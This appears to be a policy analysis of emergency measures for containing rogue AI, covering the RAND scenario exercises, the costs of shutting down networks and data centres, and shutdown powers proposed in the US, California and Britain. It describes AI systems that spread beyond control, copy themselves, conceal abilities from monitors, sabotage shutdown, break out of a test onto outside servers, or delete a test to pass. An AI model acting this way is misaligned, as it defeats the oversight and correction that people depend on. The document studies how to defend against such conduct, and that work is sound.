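*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND that tested what senior officials might choose to do. Participants played the US president's main security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

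In the first part, players found that the best responses to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI system were incompatible. They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four sessions, they questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of computer-controlled machinery and utilities. They asked for ways to shut down the riskiest systems first, manual backups, and estimates of the side effects.

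Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, so the exercises are better evidence of what planners would ask for than of what a government could do. Isolating a data centre is also not quite "no-regret", because it harms its customers somewhat even when the suspicion is correct.

### Why a worldwide network shutdown is hard

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. One of the paper's three options is to shut down the internet.

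The internet has no central switch, and its parts have many owners. Most of the largest backbone companies, which carry traffic between other networks, are probably based outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list of them. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is more concentrated. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters on US territory. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day after the root servers stopped.

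Physical disconnection would be even slower. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links. Closing the busiest exchange points would disrupt most traffic, but closing all of them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between governments. Disconnection would also harm payments, public safety services and industrial controls, and responders would have to coordinate without the internet.

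Vermeer's other two options are no easier. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with the electromagnetic pulse. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for a first strike. The second is to release specialised AI tools to compete with the rogue system or remove it. Those tools are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

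Vermeer excluded local measures such as splitting a network or cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimism does not apply to Class 0 or to much of Class 1. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper for RAND, points out that disruption does not require a complete shutdown. Vermeer also concludes that governments and companies that coordinate before a crisis could act quickly at local, regional and national levels and would rely less on drastic unilateral measures.

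### When a measure is worth its cost

A measure is worth taking when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *H* is the harm the measure would avert if it is, and *C* is the cost of the measure. The break-even probability is *C*/*H*. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Measure | Cost | Harm averted if the threat is real | Break-even probability | Net benefit at *p* = 10% |
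|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling one model | $2 million | $100 million | 2% | +$8 million |
| Isolating one site | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% | +$50 million |
| Regional shutdown | $10 billion | $40 billion | 25% | –$6 billion |

At a probability of 10%, officials should isolate the site. Throttling would also be worthwhile, but it achieves less, and a regional shutdown would on average cause greater losses than it prevented. At 3%, only throttling is worthwhile.

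When several measures pass the test, officials should compare the extra harm that the stronger one averts with its extra cost. Moving from isolation to a regional shutdown averts another $39 billion in harm and costs another $9.95 billion, so it makes sense only if the probability of that harm is above about 25.5%. The threshold for moving from throttling to isolation is about 5.3%.

Gruetzemacher argues that a class of containment becomes justified when the damage from the incident reaches roughly the damage that the containment itself would cause. His rule matches the formula when the threat is certain and the measure would avert all of the damage. Early in an incident neither is true, and a rule based on damage already done would hold officials back until much of the harm had happened, whereas the formula lets them act on harm still to come.

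It leaves out the value of time. In the earlier timing example, the unprepared responders detect the incident after 10 hours and have 14 hours left before it outgrows them. If they throttle the system at once and halve its rate of spread, they have 28 hours. A cheap, reversible measure can be worth more than the harm it directly averts, because officials can use the extra time to improve their estimate of *p*.

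### False alarms

A monitor that runs one check a day and gives a false alarm 1% of the time will produce

365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year.

The chance that the monitor runs for a whole year without a false alarm is under 3%. If 50 data centres each ran such a monitor, officials would receive about 180 false alarms a year, or one every two days.

The share of alarms that are real matters more. If real incidents happen once in ten years on average and the monitor catches 90% of them, it gives 0.09 true alarms a year and 3.65 false ones, so about 2.4% of alarms are real. With the costs in the table, this justifies throttling but nothing stronger.

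A second check changes the result if it does not share the first one's faults. The next table assumes that the second check also catches 90% of real incidents. A fully independent check wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, compared with 20% for one that relies on some of the same logs or software as the first.

| Evidence | Probability that the threat is real | Strongest measure justified |
|---|---|---|
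| One alarm | 2.4% | Throttling |
| Confirmation from a partly dependent check | 10% | Isolating one site |
| Confirmation from an independent check | 69% | Regional shutdown |

This supports Gruetzemacher's view of which measures to automate. In this example, a breaker that throttled a model at every false alarm would waste $7.3 million a year, and stopping the occasional real incident would save about as much. A breaker that shut down a region each time would waste $36.5 billion a year. The cost of false alarms is also a reason for officials to arrange an independent check at a low readiness stage, since they will not have time to do so during an incident.

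The assumed rate of real incidents is the weak point. So few incidents are on record that the rate could be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change the figure in the first row of the table from 2.4% to about 20% or 0.2%. The warning levels of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could help officials adjust the estimate as evidence builds, but each level would first need a probability.

### Backups, manual operation and continuity

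Lowering *C* has the same effect on the decision as raising *p*. If backups reduced the cost of isolating a site from $50 million to $10 million, the break-even probability would fall from 5% to 1%, and a single alarm would justify isolation. Recovery preparations therefore also make early containment easier to defend.

Containment would be highly disruptive at present because so much already runs on AI. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses in the US public sector, meaning that an AI system's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. It recommends fully duplicating critical data centres, including their power, cooling and AI hardware, with standby sites in the same region and others hundreds of miles away. Electricity is the main obstacle to this duplication. As of May 2026, an estimated 60% of the US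 data centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill.

Containment plans need to account for backup sites, because many services move automatically to a second site when the first one fails. If the suspect model is part of such a service, isolating the first site could start the model again at the second. Operators would have to decide beforehand which workloads may move and which must stay off.

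Abrupt shutdowns can also harm the power grid. The American Security Project warns that attackers who manipulated a data centre's workload could make its power demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, possibly setting off failures across connected networks. A containment order that cut the power without warning might do the same. Grid operators should therefore take part in shutdown drills, and sites should power down in steps where time allows. It is unclear who would arrange this in the United States, where data centres are not among the 16 designated critical infrastructure sectors and no federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to disruptions at them.

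Manual operation matters most for the services that depend on the data centres. The 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline affected the company's billing and disrupted fuel supplies to the US East Coast. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) suggests that a key failing may have been the lack of proper plans for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand. The essay recommends the US military's practice of keeping a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency system for anything essential. For a hospital that schedules operations with a cloud AI service, these might be the service itself, a second provider, ordinary software on the hospital's own computers and a paper diary, which works only if staff have practised using it.

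Organisations can also avoid some of their dependence on AI systems. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and scrutinising uses in critical infrastructure, the military and AI research especially closely. They present this as a way to prevent loss of control, but it would also make containment less disruptive, because fewer essential services would stop when operators disconnected a system.

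### Whether the costliest class could ever be used

Class 2 would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the confident verification he requires before it is used may be unlikely to come quickly. A government might therefore have to choose between the risk of acting too late and the risk of causing a catastrophe over a false alarm. A critic could reasonably conclude that no leader would ever order Class 2.

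In the decision rule, *H* is the harm that the measure averts, which can be much smaller than the harm threatened. If a Class 2 shutdown cost $10 trillion and was certain to prevent a $1,000 trillion disaster, the break-even probability of disaster would be 1%. If the shutdown had only a one in ten chance of working, it would avert $100 trillion on average and the break-even probability would rise to 10%. Vermeer's analysis gives good reason to expect any worldwide measure to have low odds of success. With stakes this large, small errors in *p* can also reverse the answer, so it is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence than the formula alone requires.

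Gruetzemacher proposes reducing the damage a shutdown would cause. He argues that leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they knew people would still have food, medicine and some power. He adds that an AI system weighing whether to seize control might be deterred if it expected leaders to order one. This is speculative, since it assumes the system would reason about the threat and believe it. The argument for reducing damage is sounder, but little of the preparation has begun. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted on their findings.

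Even so, much of the preparation would be useful without Class 2. Food reserves and manual controls at power stations would also help after a hurricane or an ordinary cyberattack. But the United States usually responds to disasters by sending help from regions that escaped them, and a wide shutdown would leave few such regions, so local stocks would have to last longer than they do after a storm.

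## The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States

Stopping one model at its developer does much less damage than shutting down the data centres around it, but the developer must have built a way to do it. No federal law in the United States requires that. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working means of stopping their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order them to use it without the president first declaring an emergency.

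### Who the bill covers

A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

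The amount of computing needed to reach the first threshold depends on the price of computing. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a model that takes 60 million chip-hours to train costs $120 million, which is above the $100 million threshold. If the price falls to $1, the same training run costs $60 million and the model falls below the threshold, although it is no less dangerous.

The revenue test has a more awkward gap. If "such technology" means a single model, the developer of a model first sold in 2026 would be exempt from the bill during the model's first year on the market, because the model earned nothing in 2025. CISA could avoid this in its first rule by reading the phrase as a company's whole line of large AI systems. A company that trained a powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt under either reading.

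Orders under the bill would go only to covered entities. A cloud company that sells access to a large model might be one, but a data centre that only rents out servers would not, and neither would a network operator. If a model had copied itself onto rented machines, its developer could obey an order in full while the copies kept running. Officials would need some other power to stop the copies.

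### What companies must be able to do

The bill separates capabilities that CISA must require from those it must only consider requiring.

| Capability | CISA must require it | CISA must consider requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from processing requests | Yes | |
| End users' access | Yes | |
| Suspend particular accounts or patterns of use | Yes | |
| Shut the system down | Yes | Yes |
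| Throttle its speed, user access or compute | | Yes |
| Disable or restrict one of its abilities | | Yes |
| Suspend the system | | Yes |
| Move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version | | Yes |

The right-hand column shows the "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. Its measures would be matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. CISA could consider the framework and then decide against it.

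Under the bill's wording, a company might need only the ability to suspend accounts and to carry out a complete stop. That would leave much of the gap that Rep. Ted Lieu wants to close. In an article defending the bill, he complained that when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June, Washington had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". Descriptions of the bill often miss this limit in the wording. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists throttling among the abilities that developers would have to maintain, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists both throttling and restricting individual capabilities.

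The bill also does not require testing of the shutdown equipment before an emergency. CISA would publish voluntary standards within 180 days of enactment, and it could investigate companies and subpoena their documents. But the only compulsory check comes after a company has confirmed that it carried out an order, so a company could first discover that its switch is faulty when it has to use it.

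### An incident must already have occurred

The most important legal difference is that the graduated framework would apply on evidence of a credible risk, while the Secretary may order action only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Before that, the government can write rules, demand information and sue a company that lacks the required capabilities, but it cannot order the company to slow a model down. Readiness before an incident is therefore mostly the developer's duty.

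The bill lets the Secretary order throttling only after an incident has happened, the same condition it sets for a full shutdown. Suppose an outside evaluator tells CISA that a widely used model can probably disable its own monitoring. The developer could throttle the model while it investigates, but if it refused, the Secretary could not order it to do so until an incident occurred. In the cost example in the previous section, throttling was worthwhile at a 2% probability of a real threat.

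Waiting for an incident is not always the same as waiting for harm, however. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
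- a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second requires any damage. The fourth is very broad, because it covers a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include defying instructions in critical infrastructure and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but it sets no minimum severity. A coding agent that deleted a test to pass it might qualify. The International AI Safety Report's definition sets a much higher bar. Under the bill, the Secretary could act early if a minor incident came first.

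The bill would not let the Secretary act on a predicted danger before a covered incident has occurred. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the June export-control order and the July breach, but the June order rested on a forecast that Anthropic's guardrails were too weak to prevent serious cyberattacks. The Secretary could not have used this bill to do the same thing unless a covered incident had also taken place.

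Requiring a past event makes sense because a court can check whether something happened more easily than it can check a prediction, and an official with a grudge against a company would find it harder to invent a pretext. But the requirement also delays action. Congress could reduce the delay by allowing reversible measures, such as throttling, that need only evidence of a credible risk and expire after a few days, while reserving shutdown orders for incidents that have occurred.

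### The July breach and the testing exclusion

The four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began during a test, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover the case its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists this among the bill's open questions.

The definition of red-teaming favours the government. It requires a controlled environment, simulated real-world conditions and adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. The agents' environment was no longer controlled once they were running code on another company's servers.

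OpenAI could rely on the words "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Red-teaming is structured testing with three particular features, so "other" structured testing presumably lacks at least one of them, possibly the controlled environment. The 898 hacking tasks were certainly structured. The government could reply that the break-in was outside the test even though the agents were still working on it. This is the better reading, because otherwise a developer could put an accident beyond the law by calling the work an evaluation. A judge might still disagree, and the Secretary would have to take that risk in the first hours of an emergency.

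The Act may also not authorize an order covering the unreleased prototype behind most of the breach. The prototype could be a covered technology if its training cost enough, but a covered entity must offer "such technology" to third parties. The case for an order would be clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI sold a version of it.

Timing may partly explain the poor fit. The copy of the bill that Lieu's office published has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the breach, but they had apparently settled the definitions before they could have known about it.

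The reporting rule would not have helped much either. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. Even if that period had started on 5 July, when OpenAI found its internal server compromised, the report would not have been due until 20 July, a week after the main intrusion ended.

Congress could fix the exclusion by adding one sentence that ends it as soon as a system reaches any computer or network the tester has not approved. Developers could still provoke bad behaviour in a sealed laboratory without having to report each result as an emergency.

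### Limits on an order and penalties for defying it

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It may include any of the four compulsory capabilities, and the wording leaves room for milder steps such as throttling. But a company might be unable to comply with an order to throttle if CISA had never required it to build that capability.

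After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had acted. CISA would then verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic work. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the finding and the measures ordered, but the bill sets no deadline.

The bill requires CISA to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on companies' capabilities. The section on emergency orders does not repeat this duty and requires proportionality only to the incident. A hospital that depends on the model would be safer if the Secretary also had to weigh disruption before signing an order.

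A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied automatically. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The court gives it an independent review, since the Secretary both issues the order and decides whether to reconsider it.

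The bill sets no expiry date for orders, no schedule for reviewing them, and no test for when the Secretary must lift them. The 48-hour limit makes this worse, because few companies could find and repair a serious fault in two days. A company that finished its repairs in the third month would have missed both deadlines for a challenge and would have no procedure under the bill for showing that the danger had passed. A simple remedy would be to let orders lapse after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed them based on new evidence.

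Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. The Secretary must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a penalty. Companies that correct trivial or technical breaches within 30 days would owe nothing.

These penalties would affect smaller developers much more than large ones. A company that earned $500 million a year from its models would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would cost it roughly two weeks' revenue for each day of defiance. A company that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day, so it could lose more by obeying a full shutdown than by paying the fine. For the largest developers, the stronger threat is probably the civil action the Attorney General could bring in federal court.

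### Supporters and critics

Several AI safety and policy groups support the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to brakes, which let a car go faster, and expects customers to trust developers who can stop their agents. Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls it a step towards dealing with the risk of human extinction, though more work would be needed. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is stronger evidence that voters want companies to have a switch than that they want the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it.

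Supporters describe the power differently. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says the government could order a shutdown when a serious incident occurs, which is close to the bill's text. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says it could act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That would be a stronger readiness law than the one Lieu and Moran introduced.

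Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues against the Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The July dates support his doubt, because OpenAI identified its own agents too late. Faster reporting would address that delay better than a larger shutdown power.

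Thierer also expects companies to meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. This argument is less convincing for the shutdown duty, since current law imposes no such duty. He worries that American developers would fall behind Chinese developers that the law wouldn't cover. The compliance cost of a shutdown mechanism is probably small for a company with $500 million in AI revenue, but customers might avoid a service that an official could switch off without warning.

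Thierer's warning about abuse deserves more weight. He regards a government switch over any communications technology as extraordinarily dangerous and sees a threat to free speech. According to Reason, Congress abandoned a proposed "internet kill switch" after 2010, partly over similar fears. Millions of people now write and look things up with AI models, so an open-ended order against one would affect much more than the developer's business. Giving such orders an expiry date and faster court review would answer part of this objection while keeping the power.

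### Other proposals in Congress

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) also reports that Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

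A newer proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, could allow earlier intervention. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of it on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would also create "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". This trigger looks wider than Lieu's because a model can pose a danger before anything has gone wrong. The sponsors were still taking advice on the legislative text, and the trigger's breadth will depend largely on what evidence of danger they require.

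The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would instead give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an order stays in place when officials are slow to act. A review before release might have caught weak guardrails, but it would not have stopped the July breach, which involved a prototype in testing.

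Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, as part of a legislative outline dated 30 November. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing development is not enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### California's recommendations

California considered a shutdown duty before Congress did. The state legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. A duty that starts before training has an advantage over Lieu's bill because it can cover a prototype that the company never sells.

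Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's incidents. In an executive order of 18 September, he asked for recommendations on a kill switch that independent organisations would continually verify, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). He also asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that would include events like the Hugging Face attack, which would remove the doubt over testing.

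Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the emergency services office and outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describe its main proposals, which differ from the federal bill's.

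| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Measures | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive that will remove the threat |
| Shutdown capability | Companies maintain it | Companies demonstrate it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours for critical incidents |
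| Challenge | A petition to the Secretary, and court review | Court review, with a possible temporary injunction |
| End of the order | No rule | Officials rescind it once the imminent danger has passed |
| Afterwards | A compliance audit and a report to Congress | An investigation and updated safety guidance |

California's version is closer to a complete readiness scheme because officials could act before an incident and would have to lift the order afterwards. It also has a shorter reporting period. If OpenAI had reported the takeover of its internal server within 48 hours of discovering it, the state would have known by 7 July, four days before agents ran code at Hugging Face, though officials would still have needed to recognise what the report meant.

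"Compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe is a demanding standard, but the wider trigger is open to dispute because a regulator and a developer could interpret a "serious risk" of losing control very differently. CalMatters describes the shutdown power as one for cases where a company refuses to contain its system, which would make it a last resort. The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. That would let the state slow the most worrying kind of development without finding that any particular model was about to cause a disaster.

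The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can propose bills based on them from 7 December. Congress could still limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, who helped write the bill, has since outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws. Without that change, California might keep a power to order shutdowns but lose the 48-hour reports officials would need to decide when to use it.

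## Britain's rejected shutdown power and the powers proposed in its place

Britain has fewer frontier developers than the United States, so its debate has focused more on data centres and the organisations that use AI. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that studies extreme risks, published a report on the country's readiness for a serious AI incident. Whittaker quotes the report's finding in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Existing safeguards relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

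According to TIME, CLTR wanted officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information in an emergency, and to restrict public access to their models. Over the next year ministers took some steps towards both, but they rejected a power to shut down data centres.

### What the Civil Contingencies Act requires

Ministers do have one very broad power already. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They could presumably order a data centre to power down. The monarch makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if waiting would risk serious damage. The Act sets three conditions:

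- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it;
- the need for them is urgent.

An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to supplies of food, money or energy. The regulations must be proportionate, and they lapse within 30 days, or sooner if either House of Parliament fails to approve them within seven days of receiving them.

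Ministers could act when an emergency is "about to occur", which is earlier than the Secretary of Homeland Security could act under the American AI Kill Switch Act. But they would need to believe that serious damage was imminent, and a few worrying test results would hardly support that. The definition of an emergency also might not cover an AI system that crippled the intelligence agencies without endangering the public, because the national security part covers only war and terrorism.

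Part 2 does not prepare the people who would carry out an order. A minister could sign regulations within hours, but staff at the data centre might not know how to isolate one customer. Part 1 of the Act imposes planning duties on bodies such as councils, emergency services and hospitals, but not on AI developers.

The government reviews the Act about every five years, and the 2022 review found that it was broadly meeting its objectives. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers did not use Part 2. They relied instead on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week. A government that avoided its general emergency powers in a pandemic would probably also prefer a specific law for AI. The next review, due by 2027, could at least settle whether an AI incident that damages only national security counts as an emergency.

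### Alex Sobel's clause

Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, tried to create such a law in May 2026 by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government bill extends security duties to more of the companies that essential services depend on, including data centres. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the clause. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. In a debate on 2 June, which Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) reproduces, Sobel named AI and data centres, alongside climate and nature, as the emergencies that most need agility and long-term planning.

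The text, by Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have allowed regulations that let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- a relevant network or information system has suffered a security or operational compromise;
- an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused the compromise or contributed to it;
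- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, severe and large-scale harm to human life, or significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities. This would fill the gap in the 2004 Act. But because a compromise must already exist, Sobel's power would sometimes become available later than emergency regulations.

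The clause would improve readiness mainly by requiring preparation before an emergency. Operators of data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown direction, keep a secure channel to the Secretary of State and hold regular exercises. Failing to do so would be an offence. The Secretary of State would also report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including autonomous cyberattacks and systems that escape human oversight. These reports could include a warning level, although the clause does not require one.

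Sobel told the Commons that compliance would cost little, because only a handful of data centres would need new equipment and some already had it. But the proposal's wording covered any data centre that trains, deploys or operates AI, with no minimum size, so ministers would have had to narrow it in the regulations.

The definition of "used or deployed", by contrast, is too narrow. An AI system counts only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the operators of essential services, can use it. A developer's internal prototype would fall outside the shutdown power even if it were attacking a hospital from a British data centre. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype. The operator would have had to install the switch, but the minister could not have ordered anyone to use it.

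The clause's main power would let a minister close one AI system or a whole data centre, but it does not mention intermediate measures such as throttling a model or cutting one network link. A separate enforcement power allows "any other action necessary" to control the risk, but only when an operator has broken the preparation rules or seems about to.

### Notice, court challenge and restarting

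Sobel described strong protections for operators, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Any operator that received a direction would have an immediate right to apply to the High Court, which could confirm, vary or cancel the direction or award compensation.

His text gives less than this, because the written notice and the right to go to the High Court apply only to the enforcement power. They would help an operator whose premises officials had closed for breaking the rules. An operator that obeyed a shutdown direction would get neither from the clause, though it could still seek ordinary judicial review. The notice would also come after the action, "as soon as reasonably practicable". Parliament would have to receive a report on every direction within seven days, and ministers would have to try to arrange a debate in each House.

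A data centre could not resume operations until it had reported the incident and put measures in place to prevent a recurrence. This is more of a step-down rule than the AI Kill Switch Act contains, but it doesn't specify who decides whether the measures are adequate. If one tenant's model caused the emergency and the whole building was shut down, uninvolved customers, such as a payroll company, would also have to wait for those measures. Regulations could let unaffected parts of a building restart first.

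### Lord Clement-Jones's version

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea when the bill reached the House of Lords. According to ITPro, his amendment would have given the government an emergency power over dangerous AI systems and let it shut down data centres if national security were threatened. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. That suggests they could be used earlier than the power in Sobel's clause, which applies once a system has been compromised.

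Clement-Jones also wanted to give the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, powers to set standards, inspect and enforce. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for the institute too, citing the Hugging Face breach. These powers would complement a shutdown power, because a minister deciding whether to close a data centre would need technical advice from people who had already examined the model. Without inspection powers, the institute's advice would depend on what the developer chose to share.

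### Why the government refused

The government gave different reasons for opposing the shutdown power in the two Houses' debates and in its public statements. In the Commons on 16 June, the minister Kanishka Narayan argued that the bill already contained a suitable backstop, a power for the Secretary of State to direct a regulated organisation when an actual or threatened compromise of its systems creates a risk to national security. According to Hansard, Narayan said such a direction could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel did not push his clause to a vote.

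The reply has some merit. The bill's power requires only a threatened compromise, whereas Sobel's clause required an actual one, and isolating a model does less damage than closing a building. But Sobel's clause covers the source of an attack as well as its target, while the bill's power may cover only the target. Suppose a model in a London data centre is attacking a water company. The minister could direct the water company to protect itself, but it is less clear that the minister could direct the data centre, because the data centre's own systems may be working perfectly.

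Narayan's answer also leaves out preparation. A power to order isolation does not ensure that the recipient of an order can carry it out. Sobel's equipment and exercises were meant to ensure that.

In the September rejection that LBC reported, ministers argued more broadly that many models run abroad and that blocking them in Britain would not stop their development or misuse elsewhere. Both points are true, so no British switch could end a worldwide loss of control. They are weaker as objections to containment, which aims to limit harm to people in Britain.

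The break-even rule from the section on containment helps separate the two questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rogue system could do £10 billion of damage in Britain and that shutting down a domestic site would cost £40 million.

| Share of the damage the shutdown would prevent | Harm averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £10 billion | 0.4% |
| 40% | £4 billion | 1% |
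| 5% | £500 million | 8% |

Officials need better evidence before they act if copies of the model exist abroad, but a shutdown could be justified even if it prevented only a small part of the damage. The government's argument would be decisive only if a shutdown prevented almost none of the damage, for instance because the model restarted at once in another country and kept serving the same British users. Officials would then need to cut off those users' access as well.

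Supporters replied that waiting would be more expensive. Sobel argued that one major AI-driven cyber incident could cost more than equipping every affected operator, citing the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which provides pathology services to the NHS. The attack disrupted over 11,000 outpatient appointments and directly cost at least £32.7 million. It is a clearer argument for spending on cyber security than for a shutdown power, because closing a data centre would not have restored blood testing.

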